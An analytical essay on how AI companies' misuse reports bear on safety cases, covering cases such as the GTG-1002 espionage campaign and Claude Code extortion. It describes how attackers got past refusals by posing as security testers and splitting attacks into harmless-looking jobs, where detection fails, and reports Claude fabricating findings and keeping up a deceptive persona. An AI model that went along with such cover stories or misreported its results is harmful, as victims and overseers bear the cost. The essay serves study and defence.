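# Threat intelligence reports on AI misuse as evidence in developers' safety cases

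## Two kinds of document: misuse reports and safety arguments

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish two kinds of document about misuse of their AI models. In a threat intelligence report, a company describes misuse it has investigated, usually through case studies of banned accounts used by spies, extortion gangs, propagandists or romance scammers. In a formal risk assessment, the company argues that a model is safe enough to release. It relies mostly on tests it ran before release, and concludes how much danger remains. Does that conclusion change when the company finds real misuse?

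### What a threat intelligence report contains

Security firms were publishing profiles of hacking groups long before chatbots existed, and AI companies have adopted the format. Each profile describes a threat actor, which is a person or group that carries out malicious activity for money, a cause or a state. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) is a typical example. It contains seven case studies, and the ones about scams use four headings: the actor, the actor's behavior, the completions (what the users got the model to produce) and the impact.

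One case, which OpenAI named Operation "Date Bait", was a romance scam that very likely came from Cambodia. The scammers advertised a fictitious dating service to Indonesian men and set up an AI chatbot to act as its receptionist. Human operators then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the victims for larger and larger payments. One user gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking the model for tax advice. OpenAI had much less evidence of the scam's impact. Its main source was what the scammers typed, which suggested hundreds of targets at a time and takings of thousands of dollars a day, so the company could not verify either figure.

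The reports also include only selected cases. In its September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic warned that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel ones. Readers can learn from such a report that a kind of misuse happened, but hardly anything about how often.

Anthropic gives the groups in its cyber cases GTG (Generative Threat Group) numbers, such as GTG-20006 for a Russian espionage operator. It also tries to estimate uplift, which is how much more harm someone can do, or how much faster, with Anthropic's model Claude than without it. Its investigators look at speed, scale and depth. They can't observe the same group doing the same job without Claude, so these estimates are informed judgments and should be weighed as such.

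### From the first disclosure to the long reports of 2026

The series begins on February 14, 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI jointly disclosed that five state-linked hacking groups had used OpenAI's services. Microsoft, which was tracking more than 300 threat actors at the time, identified activity coming from infrastructure it knew to be theirs and shared it with OpenAI, which closed the accounts. Microsoft's account and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) give these uses:

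- Forest Blizzard, which belongs to Russian military intelligence, researched satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, and got help with basic scripts.
- Emerald Sleet, from North Korea, looked for experts and organizations that work on defense in Asia, read up on publicly known software flaws, and drafted text for phishing (messages that trick people into giving up access or information).
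- Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connects to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, generated phishing emails, one of them meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. It also sought code for evading detection.
- Charcoal Typhoon, a Chinese group, debugged code, researched companies and security tools, and produced content for tricking its targets.
- Salmon Typhoon, also Chinese, used the models much as one uses a search engine, with questions about intelligence agencies and notable individuals. When it asked for code that looked malicious, the model declined.

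Neither company was alarmed. Microsoft described AI as "another productivity tool" for attackers and had seen no significant attack that used the models. OpenAI also tied the finding to a claim about risk. It wrote that the activity was consistent with earlier red-team assessments, in which outside experts had tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities. They had found that the model offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking beyond what public non-AI tools already allowed.

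The link was weak because the groups mostly asked for simple things. They may have received only simple help because GPT-4 could do little more, or because they didn't ask the better questions that would have shown it could do a great deal.

That May, OpenAI extended its reporting to propaganda with *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), which found that the operators had not significantly increased their audience by using its services. The assessment of hackers also stayed close to the original one for a while. As late as October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described actors who added AI to their existing ways of working instead of building new ones around it.

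Google departed from that view a month later. Its Threat Intelligence Group, a security research unit, had published a first analysis in January 2025. In the November issue of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), the group reported that attackers no longer used AI "just for productivity gains" and had begun to deploy AI-enabled malware that alters its own behavior as it runs. The same month, Anthropic documented a suspected state-sponsored campaign of largely autonomous attacks.

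Later reports described uneven progress in attackers' use of AI. Google's February 2026 issue again described productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. In March, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) called AI a "force multiplier" but said human operators still controlled objectives and targeting. Microsoft had seen attackers experiment with agentic AI, meaning models that make decisions and carry out tasks over many steps, but not at scale. By May, Google was describing the "industrial-scale application" of generative models. A companion post, *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, reported the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's makers) that Google believed someone had developed with AI.

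The autumn reports are long, and they are blunter. Google lists a reading time of 44 minutes for its September issue, *From Prompting to Autonomy*. In a majority of the operations in Anthropic's September account of cyberattacks, AI either did the work directly or orchestrated it, while humans set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. On November 16 Google published its newest issue with the subtitle "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a Google post, promoted both the findings, with the line "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived", and the company's own AI defense product. Microsoft also sells security software, so both companies gain when customers worry, and their headlines deserve some skepticism.

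Even allowing for that, the companies' descriptions of attackers changed greatly in under three years, from people who used a chatbot as a search engine to people who delegate whole stages of a break-in to AI. If developers use misuse findings in their safety arguments, those arguments should reflect a change this large.

### Safety cases and the documents that resemble them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have written them for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, which led people to doubt that following fixed design rules ensured that anyone examined the whole system's safety. The UK Ministry of Defence asks for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case", and Google DeepMind's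 *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts the ministry's definition for AI misuse.

Buhl and colleagues break a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough". In their sketch, the system's chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below one in ten million per year. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that, if all true, establish that the system meets the objective. The evidence might include test results, expert consultations and reports from outside red-teamers. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds. For example, it might hold only while certain safeguards are running, and only until the model has improved by more than a set margin. Reviewers should presume the system unsafe until the developer's argument persuades them. Buhl and colleagues concede that critics accuse safety cases of giving false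 assurance and that little empirical evidence shows they work, though most practitioners think they do.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant. It begins with a threat model, an assumed account of who would cause a harm, by what steps and with what help from AI. In this threat model, a novice with less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular route. Without its safeguards, the assistant could give such a person meaningful help, so the safety case depends on the safeguards.

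The developer hires a red team to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and records how many requests each member gets answered and how many hours it takes. It also estimates how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of time, and how much time novices are willing to put in. Safeguards lower the odds of success because novices must spend extra hours evading them to get each dangerous answer. The developer combines these estimates into an expected level of harm. The uplift is the difference between that level and the harm expected if the developer had never released the assistant. The developer commits that if the estimate rises toward the agreed limit, it will repair the safeguards or restrict access before the limit is reached.

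Anthropic's investigators thus use "uplift" for their interpretation of what happened in a case, while Clymer and colleagues use it for a forecast across everyone who might attempt misuse. The forecast doesn't draw on those cases. After release, the estimate in the example comes from the red team, which keeps looking for vulnerabilities and monitors black markets and social media for new techniques. Yet some of the claims could be checked against real misuse, including the claims that the red-teamers are more competent, on average, than actual novices and that the test requests are representative of what such users would ask.

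What companies publish resembles a safety case in varying degrees. Four kinds of document make up the formal risk assessment:

- A safety framework is a company-wide policy. It lists dangerous abilities to test for and sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. For Buhl and colleagues adherence to a framework falls short of a safety case, because the developer would still have to justify the thresholds themselves.
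- A system card accompanies the release of a model and holds mainly test results, which is to say evidence.
- A safeguards report covers the protections around a model and how the company tested them. Among the protections are classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers and block or flag dangerous ones.
- A risk report joins capabilities and protections in one assessment. Anthropic's covers the company's activities as a whole, including models it runs only internally, and the company expects to publish one every three to six months.

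Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) comes closest to the engineers' idea. It covers four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI models themselves, and automated research that accelerates too quickly. For each, it sets out a threat model, describes what the models can do and what safeguards are in place, and reaches a verdict. It has no separate sections on hacking, fraud or propaganda, the main subjects of the threat reports.

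### Four claims that real misuse could touch

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make into four categories: the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would prevent one, the AI is trustworthy despite its abilities, or credible AI advisors judge it safe. The arguments from trustworthiness and AI advisors' judgments concern how AI systems behave of their own accord, and a scammer's chat log reveals little about either. The arguments from inability and control also apply to misuse by people. Any argument about misuse also depends on a threat model and a judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable, so field evidence can bear on four claims.

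An inability claim is a claim that a model, even without safeguards, cannot give enough help to cause the harm in question. Anthropic made one in February 2026 when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not yet give well-resourced groups uplift in producing novel chemical or biological weapons. A single well-documented case of such help would damage the claim. So would the developer's own tests if they showed a dangerous ability, and the developer would then have to base its safety argument on safeguards instead.

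Opus 4.6 knows a great deal of biology and chemistry, so for weapons that already exist, Anthropic relies on a safeguard claim, which holds that a capable model's protections stop or catch those who would misuse it. The company cites its real-time classifiers, its vetting of users exempted from them, and its search for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field. Finding a real group with a working universal jailbreak would be evidence against the claim. A banned account is harder to interpret, because the safeguards caught the user, but perhaps only after the user had got what they wanted.

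The threat model can be wrong even where the tests are sound. Anthropic's threat model for existing weapons concerns individuals or small groups with limited resources. If its investigations instead turned up trained scientists at a state laboratory, a test of how much the AI model helps a beginner would not have measured how much it helps those scientists.

The last claim is that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic rated the risk from existing chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and concluded that its development and deployment of AI to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test". This claim is the hardest to overturn with any reported case of misuse, because a company weighing harms against benefits can openly count a new harm and still reach the same conclusion.

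Companies respond to the misuse they find. On its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic describes banning the accounts, using findings to improve classifiers and policies, and sharing what it learned with governments and partners. OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that every operation it disrupts enables it to refine its defenses. These changes may well make a model safer without changing the published argument for its safety. A company that changed its stated view of the risk might, for example, withdraw an inability claim, add a new kind of attacker to its threat model, or raise its rating of the remaining risk. It could also write that it had weighed the cases and seen no reason to change its view.

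## How misuse is found, investigated and made public

A case of misuse can change people's view of a risk only after someone at the company notices it, works out who is behind it and decides to make it public. Anthropic divides this work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft describe similar work in their case studies. Companies miss or leave out cases and details along the way, so the public reads about only a small, non-random sample.

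### From the first signal to the ban

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for experiments on a virus, along with every exchange connected with the request. Anthropic's staff looked further because the application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks that disguised where the traffic came from, and told governments and the other AI labs affected. The operator regained access within days. In September Anthropic published the case without naming the country or the institute.

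Other investigations start with a tip. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. A warning from OpenAI about people who had returned to ChatGPT after a ban led Anthropic to a campaign in Kenya. Anthropic says its own detection systems or investigators found the other seven of the nine influence operations in its September report. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes users' reports of content as a second channel alongside the company's own detection.

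A single prompt rarely shows whether someone is misusing a model. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Its models refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably put them together elsewhere. OpenAI's investigators therefore look for patterns of behavior over time. This works better for heavy users than for someone who asks a few careful questions from an account with no prior signs of misuse, because the heavy users leave much more evidence.

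Attribution often depends on the users' carelessness. Anthropic found that Iranian propagandists hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers but told Claude where they worked and had it produce documents with their institution's branding. OpenAI connected a set of Chinese-language accounts with known hacking groups partly because the email address used to register one of them had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Without such traces, the companies stop short of attribution. OpenAI judged some Korean-language accounts consistent with North Korean hackers but did not attribute them. When another user claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, OpenAI published the claim but said it had no independent evidence for it.

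Even a firm attribution may not cover everyone involved. In October 2026 OpenAI described a Russian operation that ran a fake research center in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the local staff apparently did not know who employed them.

Developers often ban users for simpler reasons than the harm involved. Anthropic bars users in China, Russia and Iran, among other places, and it banned the researchers in its two cases on venoms and toxins for breaking that regional rule. A company can enforce such a rule without deciding what a scientist intended, so the ban is weak evidence of how dangerous the company thought the work was. Bans also don't stop determined people for long. One producer of fake news in Bangladesh went through 29 Claude accounts. A consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance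 system for Mali's intelligence service lost the account, but the finished system kept running on its own hardware.

After a ban, the investigators' findings go to the people who maintain the safeguards. Anthropic has built detectors based on the habits of banned propagandists, and recently launched classifiers that look for work on weapons and high-yield explosives. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of hackers' accounts by Anthropic staff, led the company to expand its classifiers to cover the techniques most typical of high-risk users. In a single sentence in the summary of its October 2025 report, OpenAI lists threat modeling among the things its safety teams improve with information from disrupted operations. Of all these changes, improved threat modeling is the most closely related to the safety argument.

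Companies also share more with each other than they publish. When Anthropic reported on a network of deceptive dating apps, it published web domains and a server address but sent the details that identified the apps' publishers directly to Apple and Google. Companies can also learn from each other's public reports. OpenAI learned from one of Anthropic's that an influence operation described in it was run by an actor OpenAI had banned the year before.

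### What each company can see

Anthropic and OpenAI see what people type into their services, often at an early stage, but they know much less about what those people go on to achieve. A social network usually sees a propaganda campaign once the posts are circulating, whereas Anthropic may see the people behind it choose targets and draft the material. Anthropic can't follow the campaign after it goes live, so it relies on public reporting, open-source research and data from other platforms to learn what happened next. Similarly, OpenAI could describe in detail the methods of people who used ChatGPT to apply for remote jobs under false identities, but it couldn't independently assess whether the scheme worked.

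Developers also can't see everything that happens on their own services. Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their prompts and answers, and the virologists' platform used such a service to hide its content from Anthropic. Resellers mix the traffic of unrelated people, so one apparent account may be a dozen customers. Thieves who use a stolen API key (the credential that lets a program call the model) blend in with its rightful owner. Users can also switch to another company's model for any step, as OpenAI pointed out in February 2026 about a Chinese influence operator who used several models.

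Google's Threat Intelligence Group draws on misuse of Gemini, its own research and the work of Mandiant, Google's incident response business, which investigates break-ins at other organizations. Google can therefore examine attacks in which the attacker used somebody else's AI. One example is the zero-day exploit it reported in May 2026. Google did not believe the criminals had used Gemini, but it had high confidence that they had used some model, because the code was laid out like a textbook, with many explanatory notes and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google then worked with the software's maker to disclose the flaw.

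Unlike a chat log, the code shows what the attacker ended up with. But it doesn't show which model wrote it, what the attacker asked for, or how often the model refused, all of which one would need to know to judge a particular company's safeguards.

Microsoft starts by tracking attackers, whom it groups under names such as Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet. It follows them mainly through attacks on its customers and cloud services, and infers their use of AI from the traces they leave. In Coral Sleet's malware, it found green check marks and red crosses used as status markers, along with chatty comments like those coding assistants write. Investigators can use such signs only when people leave them in. One scam network that OpenAI banned had asked ChatGPT to remove em dashes, which many readers had come to treat as a sign of AI text. To see attackers' conversations with AI models, Microsoft may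 need a partner, as when it worked with OpenAI on Emerald Sleet, the North Korean group in the 2024 disclosure.

Occasionally two companies' reports together give a fuller account than either company could have given from its own data. In July 2026 Microsoft described a method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi, and named it CaptiveCrunch. Two months later Anthropic reported that a Russian espionage group used the same method, and that the group had AI agents check whether security products had detected its malware and rebuild it if they had.

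### What the companies count

Companies publish few totals, and each company counts something different. Anthropic's totals are the largest. The table below draws on three versions of its transparency page: *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025 and 2026). The row for late 2025 comes from No AI Lockout, a campaign site for people shut out of their accounts, which repeats Anthropic's numbers.

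| Period | Accounts Anthropic banned | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

The last total is almost eight times the one before it, but this does not show that dangerous use rose eightfold. Anthropic counts bans under its usage policy, terms of service and regional rules together and does not break them down by harm, so a ban for extortion counts the same as a ban for signing up from a blocked country. The pages from 2025 mention only the usage policy, so the later total may also include more kinds of ban. Some of the bans were mistakes, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 in the first half of 2026, equal to about a tenth of the appeals. Only child sexual exploitation has its own figures, with 15,079 reports sent by the company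 to the US clearinghouse for such material in those six months.

OpenAI counts networks, and it disrupted and reported more than 40 between February 2024 and October 2025. A network can be one person with a handful of accounts or an entire scam compound. OpenAI also offered a rare ratio, estimating that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to commit them. Microsoft mentions "thousands of accounts" connected with fraudulent IT workers, but this measures the fraud rather than the use of AI in it. The summary of Google's May 2026 issue mentions disabled accounts but gives no number.

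Two of Anthropic's figures are closer to a rate. Guru and colleagues analyzed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each user's risk from 0 to 100, based on threat profile, how much the model had contributed, and the actual or possible impact. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The rise is large, but they had selected accounts they knew enough about to classify the techniques used, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

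The other figure comes from a search of 30 days of activity associated with what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions, which found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both good and harm. Readers could not have inferred that proportion from the report's five biological case studies alone. Regular searches like this, published with their full methods and results, would be more useful to a risk assessor than several additional case studies.

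The number of case studies varies with a report's scope. OpenAI's June 2025 report had ten. Its June 2026 report and its October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, each had two because they covered narrow themes.

### Why companies publish, and what they hold back

Anthropic says it has "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services". It hopes that disclosure will help other developers recognize the same patterns and governments see new threats more clearly. OpenAI says it shares its findings so that industry and society can identify and avoid such threats. These stated aims are credible, since information from one company has helped another find real operations.

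Publicity might also deter people. Anthropic named a French advertising agency and an Istanbul technology firm that it had linked to influence operations, and a business that depends on its clients' trust has more to fear from being named than from having its account closed. The effect on anonymous criminals and intelligence services is doubtful. Several groups tried to return after a ban, and the scammers who removed their em dashes had evidently followed the public discussion of how to spot AI text. Attackers can also learn from these reports, so companies have a sensible reason to leave out technical detail.

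Anthropic did not disclose the institutions, the countries, or the specific agents or techniques in its biological cases. It explained that the people involved are working scientists, that it does not assert they meant harm, and that naming them or their laboratories could put them in danger. Withholding these details seems right, but it also means that outside experts can't check Anthropic's judgment that the work was worrying.

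Reputation affects which cases developers publish. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) is devoted to two Chinese campaigns that got little genuine attention. One spread complaints about data centers and electricity prices. OpenAI linked the other to accounts that accused ChatGPT of leaking user data, an accusation it called "entirely false". It argued that the campaigns mattered because of what they revealed about Chinese intentions. That may be true, but few campaigns with such small audiences get their own report, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in rebutting the accusation about ChatGPT.

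Still, Anthropic published much that a company concerned only with its image would have cut. It admits that in one Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied across many sessions without any safeguard intervening. On the dating apps, the model sometimes recognized the harm to a distressed user in its reasoning, then continued in its false persona.

The companies also want things from governments. OpenAI opened its June 2025 report with its submission to the US government's AI Action Plan and a call for "democratic AI". It announced the report on the Chinese campaigns under the heading "Global Affairs". Anthropic ends its biological cases by arguing for trusted access, under which only users whose identity and purpose the company has checked would get the most sensitive capabilities. The cases support that proposal, but Anthropic chose which ones to include.

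Legal exposure is the hardest motive to document, because a company that kept quiet on its lawyers' advice would be unlikely to say so. A detailed account of a safeguard's failure could help someone suing the company, but none of the four gives this as a reason for leaving anything out. The law's visible effect is to force some disclosure. The EU's Digital Services Act requires Anthropic to publish reports on moderation, enforcement and complaints for certain features of Claude.ai, but the company still chooses which spies and extortion gangs to write about.

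## Extortion and espionage carried out with Claude

The main hacking cases involving Claude come from reports Anthropic published in August 2025, November 2025 and September 2026. In most of them, attackers had Claude carry out parts of the break-in, whereas the state hackers of early 2024 had mostly asked chatbots questions. Claude usually helped the attackers for some time before Anthropic closed their accounts, so the cases are evidence about Anthropic's safeguards as well as about hackers.

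### The extortionist and the ransomware seller

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) opens with a cybercriminal the company labeled GTG-2002, who used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, to break into networks and steal data. In about a month, the operation potentially affected at least 17 organizations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

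Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, collected passwords and helped during live intrusions. It then sorted the stolen files. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' data rather than lock them out of it. Claude analyzed the victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that included the victims' budget figures and employee counts. The demands generally ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

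The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions, with preferred methods and a cover story about authorized security testing. In August, Anthropic stressed that Claude still made "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as which data to take. In November, when Anthropic had a more autonomous case to report, it said that humans had very much directed the extortion. Both descriptions may be fair, but Anthropic's emphasis changed with the case it was presenting.

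Anthropic did not say whether any victim paid. It banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this kind of activity, and sent partners indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and domain names that help defenders recognize an attacker.

The same report describes GTG-5004, a UK-based ransomware seller who had advertised on criminal forums since at least January 2025. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the criminal can demand payment for unlocking them. Prices ran from $400 for the basic program to $1,200 for a tool that hides malicious programs from security software. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written or debugged the encryption or evasion techniques without Claude. It did not say how many buyers or victims there were. It banned the account and introduced new ways to detect malware that users upload, modify or generate.

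The claim about the seller's skill is an inference from the seller's requests. Heavy reliance on Claude alone doesn't show a lack of skill, since a competent programmer may use Claude for the same work to save time. In another case, a Russian-speaking developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well also relied heavily on Claude to write malware. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code. The seller's apparent inability to troubleshoot is better evidence of low skill.

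A Chinese group used Claude for longer than either of them, in a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese critical infrastructure. The group appears to have compromised telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. People ran the campaign, using Claude as an adviser, programmer and analyst for 12 of the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods.

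Anthropic found both this group and the extortionist through ad hoc threat hunting, in which investigators look for abuse on their own initiative. Automated checks had done better in October 2024 against a North Korean group that spreads malware through fake job interviews, immediately banning two of its four new accounts. The group abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. But it was using internet addresses and domains that other researchers had already linked to North Korea. The extortionist and the group attacking Vietnam were harder to catch, and Anthropic responded to both by building new detection systems.

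### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign carried out with Claude. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat put the number at four.

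Human operators chose the targets and built software that divided an attack into small jobs and passed them to several copies of Claude Code. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. Claude then mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It did most of this with ordinary open-source security tools.

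The framework stopped for human approval before Claude moved from scouting to active exploitation, before it used stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and before the group decided what data to take. In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes on review. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and analyzing a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on the task.

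Anthropic concluded that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. It based this estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but it didn't publish the calculation, and it has described the figure in different ways. In the full report, the figure is a share of "tactical" work, and in a shorter account Anthropic posted under the same title, it is a share of the campaign. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, testified under oath to Congress that December that the group had automated 80 to 90% of the work that previously required humans (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). The "tactical" version is the easiest to defend because it leaves out choosing the targets and building the framework.

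Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But the need to check results is a weak protection to cite in a safety argument, because these hackers could tolerate some wasted effort and still got into several organizations.

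Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It notified affected organizations and the authorities, improved its classifiers for hacking, and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. The bans may not have ended the intrusions, because the group seems to have handed other teams its continuing access to victims' networks.

The group got past Claude's training to refuse harmful requests by lying about who was asking, and according to Graham it also used sophisticated network infrastructure to avoid detection. Its sustained pattern of activity eventually led to its detection. Anthropic acknowledged that the deception had kept the group hidden long enough to launch its campaign. It also said that it had incorporated the attack pattern into its technical defenses and its policies on cyber harm, though this does not necessarily mean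 that it changed a risk rating.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

Security researchers quickly objected. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise and that defenders could already detect the off-the-shelf techniques it described. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the affair "a marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why the models should give attackers 90% of what they wanted when other users got obstruction and hallucinations.

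Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, was milder. She gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the case, but said outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done just as well. She wanted to know how often people had intervened, where the model had hallucinated and how reliable its output was.

Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, responded in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that Anthropic had privately shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Klein conceded that people had built the framework, the hardest part of the system, and that a human had reviewed Claude's list of a target's assets before Claude tested them. Klein said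 this human involvement was why Anthropic had not called the attack "fully automatic or fully agentic", but estimated that the same work would have needed about ten people without Claude.

The day after publication, Anthropic also corrected its short account. It had written that the AI made thousands of requests per second, and changed this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The corrected speed is still too fast for someone typing, so it supports the claim that software was driving Claude. But a simple script can also send several requests a second, so outsiders can infer little from the speed about how much judgment the operators left to the model.

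The attribution to China also drew questions. The Record noted that Anthropic had not explained it, and China's Foreign Ministry, as quoted by The Debrief, rejected an "accusation made without evidence". Klein then explained that the infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that the targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop work for a Chinese holiday. Klein said Anthropic had other evidence it could not disclose.

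Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese spies would use a closely watched American model, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. This is possible, but Microsoft and OpenAI had caught two Chinese state-linked groups using OpenAI's services in 2024, so a simpler explanation is that the hackers found American models useful and accepted the risk of being caught.

The critics had the stronger argument about autonomy. Klein describes people supervising a largely automated attack, which is a serious development, but Anthropic had introduced it as a large-scale attack "executed without substantial human intervention". Members of Congress used both versions. House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "partially autonomous". At the hearing three weeks later, Josh Brecheen,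 who chairs one of the two subcommittees involved, spoke of complex attacks with "little to no human interaction".

MITRE has since added GTG-1002 to its catalogue and attributes it to a "likely China nexus" actor. The entry is based mainly on Anthropic's report, so it adds little independent confirmation.

Anthropic's September 2026 report contains indicators for most of its cyber cases, including internet addresses and domains. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, wrote that security experts had largely applauded the report, and contrasted it with OpenAI's reports on this point. Defenders can now use the indicators to search their own records for these attackers, which answers Beaumont's practical objection for the new cases. Readers can also check the Russian espionage case against Microsoft's earlier research on the same hotel Wi-Fi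 method.

The objection still stands for GTG-1002, whose indicators Anthropic shared only in private. An internet address also can't show how much of an attack the AI carried out. To judge that, outsiders would need the kind of evidence Easterly asked for, such as prompts, failures and the number of human interventions. The 2026 report describes the attackers' workflows in more detail than the November report did, but it has much less about Claude's mistakes. Readers can't tell whether Claude had become more reliable or Anthropic had become less interested in its errors.

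### The cases of 2026

The September report covers five groups that used Claude for break-ins. The table gives the scale of each as Anthropic describes it. The numbers cannot be compared across rows because some are counts of targets and others are counts of organizations the attackers got into.

| Group | Who was behind it | Scale | Time given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | No overall count; one breach exposed data from thousands of a vendor's customers | One stolen key in use for about three weeks |
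| GTG-20006 | Espionage operators linked to the Russian state | More than 20 organizations targeted | None |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates | About 50 targeted; data or access gained at three or more | One month, for part of its research |
| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked, besides earlier victims | About four days, for the AI companies |
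| GTG-50029 | A French-speaking political hacker working alone | 42 targeted, at least 14 breached | One month |

ShinyHunters is known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to leak it unless the victim pays. Its suspected affiliates gave Claude general goals, such as getting data with a stolen credential, and left it to study the network, write and run scripts, and keep going until it was done. They may often not have understood the systems they were in. After breaching one software provider, an affiliate extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attackers then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

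The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to force the company to pay. They also reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. Some of their feats are known only from their own claims. They said they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, and one attacker boasted of collecting rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the same attacker had also extorted. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with victims, partners and authorities to repair the damage.

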